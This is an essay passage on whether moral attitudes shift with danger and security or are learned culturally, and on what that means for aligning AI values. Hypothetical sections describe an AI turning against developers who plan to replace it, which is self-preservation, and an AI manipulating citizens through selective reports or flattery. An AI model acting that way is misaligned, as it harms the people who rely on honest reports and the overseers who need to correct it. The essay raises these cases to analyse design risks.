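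Groups with a herding past are no more likely than others to have conflict when there has been no recent clash. They have more of it in the days after a clash, and the difference disappears within weeks. Their violence is therefore conditional on provocation, but Cao and colleagues attribute the readiness to retaliate to a moral code that herding produced and later generations kept. A rule like "retaliate if attacked" links a condition to a response, just as a reaction norm does, and people can learn it from their parents.

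This weakens the inference that an inherited mechanism makes people harsher when danger rises, since they may instead be following a rule their culture taught them for dangerous times. In the formula, *L* can change the rule *f* itself. We can't tell from the herding study how much of the rule is learned, because many descendants of herders still live on the same dry land and face some of the same risks.

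Migration separates people more cleanly from their ancestors' conditions. *Culture: An Empirical Investigation of Beliefs, Work, and Fertility* (Fernández and Fogli, 2009) used the 1970 American census to study women aged 30 to 40 who were born in the United States to immigrant parents. Women had more children if their families came from countries with high birth rates in 1950, and did more paid work if their families came from countries where more women had jobs. These women shared a labour market, a legal system and a welfare state, and had never lived under the conditions of the country their parents left.

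The result fits poorly with the view that family size is a typical case of evoked culture. It was stronger for ancestry groups that tended to live in the same neighbourhoods, as one would expect if neighbours help to keep a norm going. But the study compares American women with each other, so it doesn't show how far all of them had moved from their grandmothers' family sizes. Conditions could have caused a large fall in family size across all the groups, while traditions caused the differences that remained between them.

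Past conditions may even affect how closely people keep to tradition. Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, found that peoples whose ancestors' climate varied more from one generation to the next now attach less importance to tradition. The models of copying and checking predict this, because old advice is less useful where conditions keep changing.

Behaviour can change much faster than tradition. Diplomats at the United Nations in New York used to ignore parking tickets without penalty, and those from more corrupt countries did so more often. Grosjean cites research by the economists Fisman and Miguel, who found that the diplomats' country of origin stopped mattering once enforcement began. Their behaviour responded to enforcement almost at once, but there is no reason to think that their moral views about parking did.

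### When attitudes change faster than conditions

Acceptance of homosexuality poses the opposite problem. According to Gallup, support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose 43 points, from 27 percent in 1996 to 70 percent in 2021. If new adults replace one sixtieth of the adult population each year, they would have replaced about 42 percent of it in those 25 years. Even if everyone who died had opposed same-sex marriage and every new adult had supported it, this turnover would have raised support by only 42 points. With the 41-point gap between old and young that Inglehart reported for homosexuality in western Europe, turnover would explain only about 17 points.

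So a great many people must have changed their minds, and repeated interviews with the same people also suggest this. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey 2020) uses an American survey that interviewed people three times, two years apart. On most topics, people who changed an answer tended to return to their old one, but changes were more likely to last on some topics, including gay rights. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 14 percent of American adults said they had once opposed same-sex marriage and now supported it. They made up 28 percent of its supporters.

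It is hard to find a change in living conditions that matches the rise in American support for same-sex marriage. Gallup found 40 percent support in May 2009 and 53 percent in May 2011, and unemployment was about 9 percent both times. If support followed people's current security, as the materialism of west Europeans partly did, it should have stalled after the financial crisis. Falling disease doesn't fit well either, because Americans began to disapprove less of homosexual relations in the early 1990s, when deaths from AIDS were still rising.

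Inglehart, Ponarin and Inglehart (2017), in *Cultural Change, Slow and Fast*, offer an explanation in which security still matters. Societies in which many children died needed high birth rates, and their norms condemned sex that didn't lead to children. As life became safer, each new generation found these norms less compelling. At first attitudes changed only as fast as generations replaced one another, because most people still held the old view and others wanted to fit in with them. Once supporters of the new norms approached a majority, the wish to fit in began to favor those norms, and attitudes changed much faster.

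In a simple model, a pull towards the majority can greatly amplify a change in private leanings. Suppose that these leanings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that everyone above zero accepts homosexuality. If growing security moves the average from -0.25 to 0.25, acceptance rises from 40 to 60 percent. Now suppose that everyone is also pulled towards the majority view by an amount equal to the share who accept minus the share who reject. In a country split 80 to 20, this moves everyone's leaning 0.6 towards the majority view. The same private shift can then take acceptance from about 20 percent to about 80 percent.

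If the pull is 50 percent stronger, conditions no longer determine the outcome. With the average private leaning at exactly zero, acceptance can be stable at either 14 or 86 percent, depending on where it started. Two equally secure countries with equally tolerant private leanings could therefore differ greatly in what their people say and do. Nettle and Heintz describe this dependence on history.

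The tipping-point account therefore depends partly on transmission, with people adopting a view because others hold it. In this account, security supplies the initial push, but other things could have supplied it instead or added to it. In the Pew survey, 32 percent of those who had changed their minds said it was because they knew someone gay. Activists had urged gay people for decades to tell their families and colleagues, and doing so became less risky as people became more accepting. Contact and acceptance could then have reinforced each other without any change in wealth or safety.

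Experiments show that conversation can change attitudes while conditions stay the same. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably Reducing Transphobia*, arranged for canvassers in Miami to talk to voters on their doorsteps for about ten minutes and ask them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. Voters became more positive about transgender people, and the effect lasted at least three months. (An earlier and more famous study of canvassing on same-sex marriage is worthless as evidence. The journal *Science* retracted it in 2015 after other researchers found irregularities in the data.)

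Contact and activism explain less well why they succeeded where they did. Acceptance has risen most in rich and secure countries and has hardly risen in many poor ones. Security may have made people willing to listen, even if it didn't determine what they came to think or when they changed their minds.

Moral change can also reverse in part of a population. Overall American support for same-sex marriage was 68 percent in 2025, slightly below its peak of 71 percent. Among Republicans it fell from 55 percent in 2021 to 41 percent in 2025, while among Democrats it rose from 83 to 88 percent. Both groups lived through the same pandemic and inflation, so those conditions don't explain why they moved in opposite directions. Some of the fall may come from supporters of same-sex marriage leaving the Republican party. Another likely cause is what party leaders and media told their audiences.

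*The Backlash Against the Silent Revolution* predicts a reaction of this kind, also with a tipping point. When people with traditional views become a minority, they come to feel like strangers in their own country, and populist leaders can direct their resentment at immigrants, gay people or liberal elites. Older Europeans can have a large effect on elections even as their share of the population shrinks, because they are much more likely to vote.

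These two uses of the idea are in some tension. In one, members of the shrinking side give in to the new majority, and in the other they turn against it. Different people can react in different ways, but a theory that allows both reactions needs to predict who will have which, or it will fit any survey result.

### Dangers that people know only from others

Unlike water fleas, people mostly learn about distant enemies from one another. Buchanan and Powell accept this and count "testimony" among the ways people detect threats from other groups.

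People also learn who the outsiders are. Psychologists can get people to favour their own group by dividing them into temporary, almost meaningless groups. So the evolved tendency, if there is one, doesn't specify who the outsiders are, and culture can turn it against fellow citizens.

Researchers can use radio to study learned danger, because whether a village receives a station depends on hills and distance. In *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism*, DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2014) studied Croatian villages near Serbia some years after the war between the two countries. In villages that could pick up Serbian public radio, which broadcast for listeners in Serbia, more people voted for extreme Croatian nationalists and there was more anti-Serb graffiti.

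The listeners became more hostile, whereas simply absorbing what they heard should have made them friendlier to the Serbian point of view. This is what one would expect if the broadcasts worked as signs of a threatening neighbour, and it is about as close as evidence from ordinary life gets to showing an evoked response. But the cue was a message, and the people it affected already knew which side was theirs, both from the war and from what others said about it.

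Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, found that antisemitic broadcasts in Nazi Germany were most effective in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired where antisemitism had historically been weak. Listeners heard much the same warnings about the same supposed enemy, but the tradition they already had determined which way they responded.

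Suppose people in a town turn against a minority after hearing that it is plotting against them. They learned from others about the supposed plot and that these neighbours are a separate group. Their own tradition taught them whether to expel enemies, boycott them or pray for them. The conditional psychology may explain their readiness to become harsher once they believe in the danger. The rumour would be harmless without that readiness, but the readiness does not explain the rumour, the group boundary or the customary way of treating enemies.

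A further difficulty is that Buchanan and Powell's list of threats includes, besides disease, violence and competition for resources, beliefs and practices that clash with a group's values and so endanger its cohesion. Growing acceptance of homosexuality is then itself a threat cue for people who disapprove of it, and the backlash would be an evoked response to other people's moral change. This may well be how it feels to those involved, but the explanation becomes empty if *C* includes the moral attitudes of one's neighbours. It would be better to treat clashes of values as a separate cause.

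### A weaker claim

Defenders of the explanation from conditions can drop the conclusion that people did not learn the change from one another. They can make the more modest claim that the evolved psychology explains the direction and timing of moral change, while culture supplies the details, such as who counts as an outsider and which norms people adopt. On this view, danger makes people more exclusivist, but their traditions and leaders determine whom they exclude. Safety makes them more open to inclusion, but it takes something like the British campaign against slavery to turn that openness into a particular demand.

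The claim about the direction of moral change holds up fairly well in the hard cases. Southern violence lasted longest where the law was weak and has faded as institutions improved. Acceptance of homosexuality has grown most in secure countries. Croats who heard Serbian radio became more nationalist. None of these findings contradicts the claim, though other explanations could also account for them.

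The claim that changing conditions explain the timing of moral change has much weaker support. Honour culture has outlived the conditions that favoured it by generations, while support for same-sex marriage rose by 13 points in two years without a comparable change in security. Conditions seem to explain timing mainly when they change suddenly, as in a war or an attack. For slower changes, the arrival of a message, a campaign or a new majority often predicts the timing better. The account would be easier to defend if its defenders claimed to explain timing only for sudden shocks.

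Even the claim about direction is falsifiable. If moral change came only from the transmission of ideas, safe societies could move towards exclusion as easily as towards inclusion. Suppose that 20 countries become steadily safer over thirty years, and that their people feel safer too. If direction were a matter of chance, 15 or more of them would become more inclusivist only about 2 percent of the time. If about half became less inclusivist, that would be strong evidence against the claim. The countries would need to have little contact with each other, because a single fashion spreading among them could also make most of them more inclusivist.

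Responses to sudden danger offer another test. Some religious communities teach their members to meet violence with forgiveness and to shelter strangers in hard times. If such communities reliably became more generous to outsiders when attacked, while others became harsher, culture would determine the direction of the moral response as well as its details. Researchers would need to examine feelings and private choices as well as public statements, since people who feel hostile may still repeat what their religion teaches.

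Descendants of immigrants can provide evidence over a longer period. If the claim is right, inherited differences in how people treat outsiders should shrink when groups live under the same conditions for several generations. But they would also shrink if the children learned from their new neighbours. Communities that live in safe, rich countries but keep their own schools and media and have little to do with outsiders can help distinguish these explanations. If safety by itself makes people more inclusivist, these communities should slowly become more inclusivist too. If their attitudes stayed the same after several generations of safety, then safety would at most make people receptive to ideas from elsewhere.

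## Whether an AI would need the mechanism or the moral content

If people's moral attitudes depend on their conditions, a record of those attitudes goes out of date when the conditions change. This matters to anyone trying to build an AI that acts on human values, because the obvious way to find out what people value is to ask them, and their answers reflect present conditions.

### The argument for copying the generator

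Suppose a developer trains an AI to reproduce the moral judgments of a million people in 2026. In the formula *A* = *f*(*M*, *C*, *L*), the developer has copied *A* under present conditions *C* and with the ideas *L* that people have learned so far. If a war later cuts off trade, or new technology makes everyone rich, people's attitudes will shift but the AI's copy will stay the same. To follow human values into the new conditions, the AI needs the mechanism, *f* together with *M*, as well as the judgments from 2026.

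This argument is incomplete, because the developer could ask people again. Even when American support for same-sex marriage rose by 13 points in two years, a copy of people's views updated every year would never have been more than about seven points off at that average rate. Asking again is not enough if conditions change faster than the developer can ask, or if the AI must make irreversible plans for conditions that don't exist yet.

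Both situations are plausible for a powerful AI. But the measured effects of sudden shocks on attitudes are mostly small. A copy of New Zealanders' attitudes made before the pandemic would have been wrong about their warmth towards Chinese people by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The argument therefore depends mainly on what people would do in far more extreme conditions, where we know least about the generator.

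### Three things "need" could mean

An AI could have the mechanism as part of its own motivation, so that signs of danger made the AI care less about outsiders. It could instead accurately model the mechanism in people, and predict how danger would change their attitudes while its own motives stayed the same. Or it could defer to whatever people want at each moment, without any theory of why they want it.

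If the aim is only to keep up with people's changing values, a good model of people or a habit of deferring to them could be enough. A nurse can predict that a frightened patient will snap at visitors without being frightened herself, and a waiter can bring people what they order without understanding hunger. So the argument for copying the mechanism that generates those values gives no reason to make it the AI's own motive.

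Safety doesn't seem to require a human-like moral psychology either. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI's concepts and drives need not be especially human-like, as long as they produce safe behaviour whenever the AI has a real opportunity to go rogue. He concedes that this leaves some standard worries unanswered, such as an AI with long-term goals finding a harmful plan that its scruples don't forbid. An AI could also be safe in this sense and still have a poor grasp of what people value.

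*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* connects having the mechanism with modelling it. People constantly simulate what others want and often enjoy fulfilling those wishes for its own sake, even for strangers. An AI also has to simulate people better to follow instructions better, so progress in capabilities may be closely linked to progress in alignment. This may be true of predicting wishes, but an AI could predict them without wanting to fulfil them, as a good swindler does with his victims. The idea bears on conditional expression only indirectly, because a simulation of what people want today could still be wrong about what they would want in a famine.

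### Why a kind upbringing is not enough

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses conditional expression in *Detached Lever Fallacy*. The title comes from a television story about an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. A captain pries a lever off the ship's bridge and takes it back to his own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too. In real life the lever would do nothing without the machinery it controls.

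Yudkowsky thinks people make the captain's mistake when they propose to make an AI kind by raising it in a loving family. A kind upbringing works on a human child because natural selection built machinery that responds to it. Every child has this machinery, so we overlook it and attribute the result entirely to upbringing, which varies. In the formula, *M* is easy to forget because it stays constant while *C* and *L* change.

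Yudkowsky's biological example is an animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather. Its genes must encode the coat, a way to sense cold, and a connection between the two, so the conditional trait is more complex than a permanent coat. By the same reasoning, he says, it is easier to program an AI to be nice unconditionally than to make it become nice if its programmers treat it well. He thinks it would be stupid and dangerous to build an AI that turns against its makers when it feels deprived or low in status, as a person might.

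This is a good reply to anyone who thinks experience alone could give an AI human values. But the claim about complexity is less general than it looks. A system that learns can come to behave differently in different conditions without anyone writing a rule for each, so a developer might produce a conditional morality by accident. An AI trained on people's behaviour in both good times and bad might well acquire one.

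*Endogenous alignment* (2026) makes the same point about the mechanism by looking at how parents teach. When children are about one, adults start teaching them to say "please" and not to hit, mostly through rewards and punishments. This works because children already have instincts that make them teachable.

### A mechanism without enemies

Steven Byrnes of the Astera Institute has the most detailed proposal for giving an AI the mechanism as its own motivation. It concerns "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical artificial general intelligence whose learning algorithms resemble the brain's. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he divides the brain into a part that learns nearly everything from scratch, including the cortex, and a part with innate circuits, including the hypothalamus and brainstem. The innate part sends out reward signals, and the learning part comes to want whatever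 has reliably led to reward. Programmers would have to write the reward signals for a brain-like AGI, and Byrnes suggests borrowing ideas from the human ones.

Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* (revised January 2026) contrasts this approach, which he calls "social-instinct AGI", with the more usual one of specifying what an AI should try to do. Developers would trust a social-instinct AGI because they understood the process that produced its goals, even if they couldn't list the goals. That is very close to copying the mechanism that generates moral content instead of the content itself.

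In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts several social rewards into four kinds, based on whether the brain currently classes another person as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about oneself.

| | The other person is thinking of something else | The other person is thinking about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: pleasure when they are happy, distress when they suffer | Approval: pleasure when they like or admire one |
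| Enemy | Schadenfreude: pleasure when they suffer | Provocation: pleasure in picking a fight |

Where a person's brain places someone between "friend" and "enemy" is a conditional trait that can change throughout life. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes describes two sisters whose parents must choose one meal for everybody. Alice wants pizza and Beth argues for sushi. Because Beth is making Alice's evening worse, Alice's brain moves Beth some way from "friend" towards "enemy", and if this goes far enough Alice becomes visibly angry and wants to punish her. Byrnes doesn't extend the example to groups, but a shortage of food might do the same to two neighbouring peoples. He describes how the circuit works in one person, and doesn't discuss whether natural selection made moralities depend on how dangerous the environment is.

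Byrnes also doesn't want to copy the instincts unchanged, and argues in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) that an AGI should do without schadenfreude and provocation. One simple way to do this would be to keep the setting permanently at "friend". The AI could still oppose bullies, since it would feel sympathy for their victims and could reason about how to stop them.

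So the most developed plan for copying the human mechanism removes the part that most resembles the switch Buchanan and Powell describe. The resulting AI would be closer to Yudkowsky's unconditional niceness than to a typical human. I think this is the right choice for an AI that people have to live with, but its attitudes would no longer change under threat the way human attitudes do.

Removing the enemy setting might also cause problems. Byrnes thinks people feel sympathy partly by briefly simulating what someone else feels, so an AI that lacked a major human emotion might simulate people badly. He suggests the AI might need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

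It would also not remove every source of exclusion. Seeing someone as an enemy is only one of five ways Byrnes lists that sympathy can fail. People may also not think about the sufferer, not see them as a person, regard them as unimportant, or wrongly believe they are doing well. Sympathy itself gives people a motive for these failures, because watching a friend suffer hurts and looking away stops the pain. Byrnes thinks approval often prevents this, since people enjoy imagining themselves as obviously compassionate.

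Severe scarcity would greatly strain sympathy, because there would be far more suffering than anyone could relieve. An AI with strong sympathy and no capacity for hatred might still learn to ignore the people it couldn't help. Someone designing an AI to avoid exclusivism would therefore need to control what it pays attention to and who it judges to matter morally, as well as how it responds to enemies.

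### Whether there is a switch to copy

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope's shard theory, developed in 2022, gives a reason to doubt that people have an innate switch of this kind. They think the genome specifies fairly crude rewards and that people form their values by learning from those rewards. A child who enjoys juice in one situation becomes more inclined to seek it in similar situations. Many such learned influences, or "shards", build up over a lifetime, and different surroundings activate different ones.

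Each brain learns its own concepts, so a concept like death probably isn't stored in a predictable place. Turner concludes that genes can't simply include an instruction to fear death. The same difficulty would apply to an instruction to distrust hostile groups.

Shard theory is relevant to conditional expression but isn't a theory of it, because it holds that a person's values vary with the situation as a result of what she learned in similar situations before. Different people would respond similarly to danger because they had similar rewards and experiences. If that is right, the mechanism that generates values includes a large part of a person's history, and a developer couldn't cleanly separate it from the moral content.

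Byrnes accepts that people learn their concepts from scratch, but thinks innate circuits can attach reactions to some of them. For example, a simple innate detector might respond to faces, and the brain could then learn to have the same reaction to the thought of a person. If so, a reaction to enemies could be innate even though nobody is born knowing who the enemy is. This seems to better explain why a wartime response appears in different countries. But his circuits are still a hypothesis, and general learning from fear and loss could explain some of the same responses.

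People also disagree about how reliably rewards lead to particular values. A commenter on *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* recalls Yudkowsky arguing that evolution had many generations to make people's rewards lead predictably to caring about things like food and other people. The commenter asked for evidence and didn't find the answer convincing. This is one side's memory of a conversation, so it is a poor guide to the strength of Yudkowsky's reasons.

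If Yudkowsky is right, the predictability comes from human rewards combined with a human life, and the same rewards in a machine with a very different life could produce a different result. Byrnes makes this point about his own proposal. Nobody could infer how a social-instinct AGI would behave from looking at people alone, because it would lack a human body and community and its designers would probably have reproduced the instincts imperfectly. Predicting its behavior would require a detailed theory of how instincts and experience combine, which doesn't yet exist.

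### Whether everyone has the same mechanism

Copying the mechanism that generates moral views would be easier if all humans shared the same one. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that complex evolved mechanisms must be nearly universal within a species, though he allows for differences between the sexes. If a mechanism needed six genes and each were present in a tenth of the population, only one person in a million would have all six (0.1⁶), so natural selection could rarely act on the complete mechanism. A complex mechanism can therefore evolve only if each gene becomes common before others come to depend on it.

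Several commenters objected that selection can keep two forms of a trait in a population when each does better while rare. One also pointed out that a gene can spread even if only a fifth of the population has the gene it depends on, provided it does no harm in everyone else. These objections weaken the word "must", but they don't make it likely that large numbers of people lack a major part of human moral psychology.

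Yudkowsky's post is relevant to conditional morality, though it doesn't mention it. If one person has the machinery for responding to danger, nearly everyone else probably has it too, but not necessarily with the same settings. In *On Universality and Uniqueness* (1990), John Tooby and Leda Cosmides treat both universal psychological mechanisms and genetic differences between individuals as products of evolution. The two can coexist, as in the water flea clones that all grew neckteeth but by different amounts.

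If people differ in this way, one person might become hostile to strangers after a single burglary and another only after a war. An AI with one built-in threshold would match only some people, so its designers would have to choose whose threshold to copy, even though everyone shares the mechanism.

### Three designs in three sets of conditions

Suppose an AI manages a country's grain reserve, and the citizens now want it to send a tenth of the grain to hungry people abroad. The country might later face severe scarcity, with the harvest failing for several years, or enjoy great security, with food so plentiful and reliable that nobody has worried about hunger for generations.

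The table compares three AIs. The first has a copy of the citizens' present attitudes, the second is motivated by the unedited human mechanism, and the third has a model of how citizens respond to conditions. For now, the second AI is assumed to react to the citizens' circumstances as if they were its own.

| | Present conditions | Severe scarcity | Security beyond anything known |
|---|---|---|---|
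| Copy of present content | Sends a tenth | Still sends a tenth, though many citizens want to keep it all | Still sends a tenth, though citizens might gladly send half |
| Built-in mechanism | Sends about a tenth if its designers set it correctly | Sends little or nothing, and may become hostile to foreigners who ask | Probably sends more, but nobody can say how much |
| Model of human responses | Predicts that citizens want to send a tenth | Predicts that many will want to stop; its instructions settle what it does | Makes a very uncertain prediction; its instructions settle what it does |

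All three designs behave much the same under present conditions, so testing them now would not show which one a developer had built. The main practical danger is that an AI that seems to have stable, generous values might be generous only while nothing goes badly wrong.

An AI that copied people's moral attitudes at one time would not improve as theirs did in good times. If it had copied prevailing British attitudes in the early eighteenth century, it would have helped run the slave trade and would have continued after the abolitionists won. In bad times, however, its failure to adapt could be an advantage. An AI that had copied the attitudes of better times would keep feeding foreigners when frightened citizens no longer wanted to, and the citizens might later be glad that it had.

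How often the copy goes wrong depends on which account of moral change is correct. Buchanan and Powell treat inclusive morality as a luxury good, so in the earlier formula, attitudes equal the smaller of *K*, the limit set by conditions, and *R*, the inclusion that a society's culture supports. Suppose *R* is 0.6, and *K* is 0.9 now, 0.3 in scarcity and 1 in great security. Attitudes would then be 0.6 now, 0.3 in scarcity and 0.6 in great security, until reformers raised *R*.

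A copy of people's attitudes made now stays at 0.6, so it differs from them only in scarcity. An AI with only *K* would be at 0.9, 0.3 and 1, so it would match people only in scarcity. On these numbers, the mechanism alone is useful only for predicting when people will become less generous. If moral change were purely evoked, the copy would also be wrong in good times, and the case for the mechanism would be much stronger.

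Deferring to the citizens seems the simplest solution, because the AI would need no theory of moral change. It would send a tenth now, stop in the famine if they told it to, and send more when they became more generous. But it couldn't act before people had made up their minds, and it may influence what they decide. In the famine, an AI that reported every theft by a foreigner and none by a citizen could turn the public against exports, then stop them on the public's instructions.

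Byrnes thinks an AI that defers to people because it wants their immediate approval will flatter them, and one that wants their eventual approval may manipulate them into giving it. His preferred plan, which he doesn't expect to succeed, is to build an AI that enjoys working out what is true and telling people even when they don't want to hear it. It would explain the options and leave people to choose. In the grain example, it would say how much grain was left and warn the citizens that hunger was probably making them more hostile.

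In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed a mathematical framework in which people's preferences change over time and an AI's actions can affect those preferences. They compared eight definitions of alignment and found that each either allowed influence people might not want or made the AI too cautious. The framework is about preference change in general, but it is relevant to conditional expression because an AI that changes how safe people are may change their values as a result.

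### What would frighten an AI

The comparison assumed that the AI with the built-in mechanism reacts to the citizens' danger. The human mechanism mostly reacts to dangers that affect a person or the people she lives with, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for a machine. An AI can't starve or catch an infection, but it could lose computing power, face competition from other AIs, or learn that its developers intend to change it or shut it down.

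If an AI's attitudes toward other groups depended on dangers to itself, they would vary independently of people's. During a famine, it might be secure and remain generous. In a prosperous, peaceful country, it might class its developers as a hostile group because they had decided to replace it. A faithful copy of the human mechanism would then make the AI a threat to people when people themselves were most inclusive.

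Roger Dearnaley's *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025) offers one way to avoid this. Dearnaley argues that evolved creatures look after themselves because natural selection made them that way, but that people build AIs and should build them to care about human well-being and not to value their own survival as an end in itself. Such an AI would have no self-protective alarm to set off, so it would lack much of the human mechanism, which natural selection shaped around survival and reproduction.

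Designers could instead make the AI respond only to danger to people. They would then have to decide which people, which is what varies between exclusivist and inclusivist morality. An AI that responded to danger to one country's citizens would turn against their enemies. If it responded equally to danger to anyone, it would have no outside group to turn against, and what remained of the mechanism would be closer to general compassion.

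Power could matter as much as danger. Byrnes worries that human decency may depend on at least a slight risk of being caught and shamed for behaving badly. An AI far more powerful than anyone around it would face no such risk, and few people have ever been in that position. After arguing both sides, he concludes that some motives, such as pride in being honest, can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AI develops them in the right way.

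### What a narrow range of conditions can't show

Modelling human responses avoids giving the AI a temper of its own, but the model has to come from data. Most detailed data on moral attitudes come from a fairly narrow range of conditions, and the AI would need the model most in conditions outside that range.

Suppose that people's security runs from 0 to 10 and that researchers can study only societies between 5 and 7. They find that the share of people who favour helping outsiders is 50 percent at 5, 60 percent at 6 and 70 percent at 7. The obvious rule is that the share is ten times the security score *s*. But any rule of the form

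share = 10*s* + *k*(*s* − 5)(*s* − 6)(*s* − 7)

also passes through all three points, whatever the value of *k*. The table shows what three of these rules predict.

| Security | *k* = 0.25 | *k* = 0 | *k* = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (severe scarcity) | 5% | 20% | 35% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 7 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 9 (great security) | 96% | 90% | 84% |

Between 5 and 7, the three rules' predictions stay within a tenth of a percentage point of the obvious rule's, so a survey of a thousand people, with a margin of error of about three points, could not reliably distinguish them. But in severe scarcity, their predictions for the share of people who would favour helping outsiders range from almost none to a third.

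Researchers can extend the range of security they study downwards by using records of wars and famines. These cases help, though the people in them also differed from modern city-dwellers in what they had learned. Researchers can't extend the range beyond the highest level of security any society has reached. Post-materialism levelled off in western Europe, which could mean that responses to security have a ceiling, or only that security had stopped rising.

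A theory of the mechanism could help if it were based on evidence other than the same surveys. If neuroscientists understood the circuit that Byrnes describes, they might be able to predict its response to unfamiliar conditions, much as an engineer can calculate when a bridge will fail without loading it to failure. This is the best reason to learn the mechanism as well as the pattern of attitudes. For now, an AI with a model of human responses should report wide uncertainty about how people would respond to extreme conditions, and avoid acting irreversibly on its best guess.

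### Why the mechanism needs content

An AI with a perfect copy of the mechanism would still have to learn a great deal, including the words for grain and foreigner, the history of the border, and what the citizens regard as a fair share. According to Byrnes, appropriate innate instincts plus appropriate life experience produce good values.

Learned content also helps determine whom we sympathize with. Byrnes thinks people have innate detectors for other people, which respond to faces, ways of walking, speech and touch. These reliably make us care about family members and leave us indifferent to bacteria. Culture makes a large difference in the cases between these extremes. For example, people who have always thought of bees as little machines may start to care about them because their friends do. An AI with only the detectors might feel sorry for a teddy bear and be indifferent to a refugee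 it knew only as an entry in a database.

Antisemitic broadcasts in Nazi Germany backfired in places where antisemitism had historically been weak, which shows how much tradition can matter under threat. An AI with the right mechanism but the wrong tradition could respond to a crisis in a way that would horrify the people it was supposed to resemble.

Byrnes is unsure how much an AI's early training would matter in the long run. He starts by assuming that an AI that keeps learning will settle into whatever suits its innate drives and the real world, much as grown-up children often abandon their parents' habits. This treats the AI's values as a lifelong switch. But he adds that AIs may take irreversible actions before they settle, and may rewrite their own code to preserve what they wanted early on. In that case early training would work like a very persistent developmental switch.

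He also describes a "value drift dilemma" that applies to any moral content. If developers lock in some present values, such as the wrongness of torture, they prevent moral growth and build a system that may break when technology and understanding change. If they lock in none, they can't predict what values the AI will eventually have. He leans reluctantly towards not locking values in, partly because human societies already live with that risk. He hopes the AI would take care to preserve what matters to it.

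On the conditional view, some values are safer to lock in than others. People condemn some acts, such as killing everyone on Earth, whether they are frightened or safe, so locking in those judgments would lose little. Locking in the present limits of concern for foreigners or animals is riskier, because these judgments are the most likely to reflect present conditions.

### Which of people's values to follow

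An AI with a good model of the citizens would know that they want to stop feeding foreigners in a famine and would want to resume afterwards, but it still wouldn't know which wish to act on. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad distinguish the technical problem of getting an AI to act on chosen values from the normative problem of choosing them. They note that technical proposals often presuppose that AIs should follow human preferences, and that the normative problem has had relatively little attention. Copying the mechanism that produces people's moral judgments addresses only the technical problem.

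The mechanism gives no reason to treat either the values people hold when they feel safe or those they hold when they are afraid as their real ones. If it is an adaptation, natural selection favoured exclusivism in danger and inclusivism in safety because each led to more descendants in its own conditions. Many people are ashamed of what they said or did when they were afraid, and few are ashamed of having been too kind in good times, which may make the values they hold in safety seem more real. But a frightened person may also think that she was naive when she felt safe, and she is sometimes right.

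Yudkowsky's best-known answer to the normative problem was "coherent extrapolated volition". An AI would work out what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish to be, and had grown up together for longer. It would then act on the wishes that converged. According to Dearnaley, Yudkowsky apparently considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it in 2004, though no widely accepted replacement exists.

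The proposal doesn't address conditional expression, but asking what people would want if they knew more would correct hostility that rests on a false alarm, such as a rumour that a minority is plotting an attack. It would not correct hostility caused by a real famine, because the hungry people may already know all the relevant facts. The result would then depend on what kind of people they wish they were, and their answer may depend on whether they are asked during the famine. Conditional values therefore add to Dearnaley's doubt about whether the process would converge on a single result, since extrapolating from a frightened population might give a different result from extrapolating from the same population in safety.

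Dearnaley would instead define human values through the evolved psychology behind moral intuitions. This psychology ranks some outcomes clearly and leaves others unranked, so it is compatible with many sets of goals. Dearnaley hopes that evolutionary theory can also explain when people's intuitions go wrong, for instance when they apply them to things that didn't exist in the ancestral environment. That would help with unfamiliar technology, but less with famine and war, which are not new and where exclusivist intuitions may be working as they evolved to.

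Contractualists base moral standards on agreement. Sydney Levine and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI systems should approximate the agreements the people affected would reach under suitable conditions, using quick rules of thumb when working out the agreement would take too much effort. Such an AI would adapt to scarcity without any fear response. People who would agree to share grain freely in a good year might agree to strict rations in a bad one, and the AI would change its behaviour to match.

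This proposal concerns the procedure behind moral norms, not evolved responses to cues, so it too only bears on conditional expression. Its great advantage is that it gives a reason for changing a norm, whereas the mechanism gives only a cause. However, the outcome depends on who takes part in the agreement. If the agreement excludes foreigners, the AI will deny them the resources they need to survive and still consider its rationing fair. If it includes only people with something to offer, the same will happen to anyone too weak to bargain. The procedure can therefore protect outsiders only if someone has already decided that they count.

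Researchers could ask the same people, once in a secure period and once in a frightening one, which of their two sets of values they would want an AI to act on in an emergency. If people chose their secure values both times, an AI that kept to those values in a crisis would be doing what people wanted even when they were frightened. If they chose whichever values they held at the time, their preference would itself depend on whether they felt secure or threatened, and the designers would have to defend their choice of values for the AI on other grounds.

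## What language models learn about conditional morality

To predict how frightened or hungry citizens would change their minds, an AI would need a record of people's moral judgments to learn from, and the largest is ordinary writing. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, train on a great deal of it, including wartime editorials, letters from famines and sermons from comfortable suburbs. During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model to improve its predictions.

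Training text could teach a model the conditional pattern without giving it any innate drive. Suppose that half the text comes from newspapers in a besieged town and half from newspapers in a peaceful port. After the words "the foreigners must", the next word is "leave" 30 percent of the time in the town and 5 percent of the time in the port. A model that didn't use signs of the siege could at best give "leave" a 17.5 percent chance everywhere. A model that used them could predict 30 percent in the town and 5 percent in the port. Training rewards accurate prediction, so it favours a link between danger and harsh verdicts, even though the model itself is in no danger.

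### Knowledge, imitation and motive

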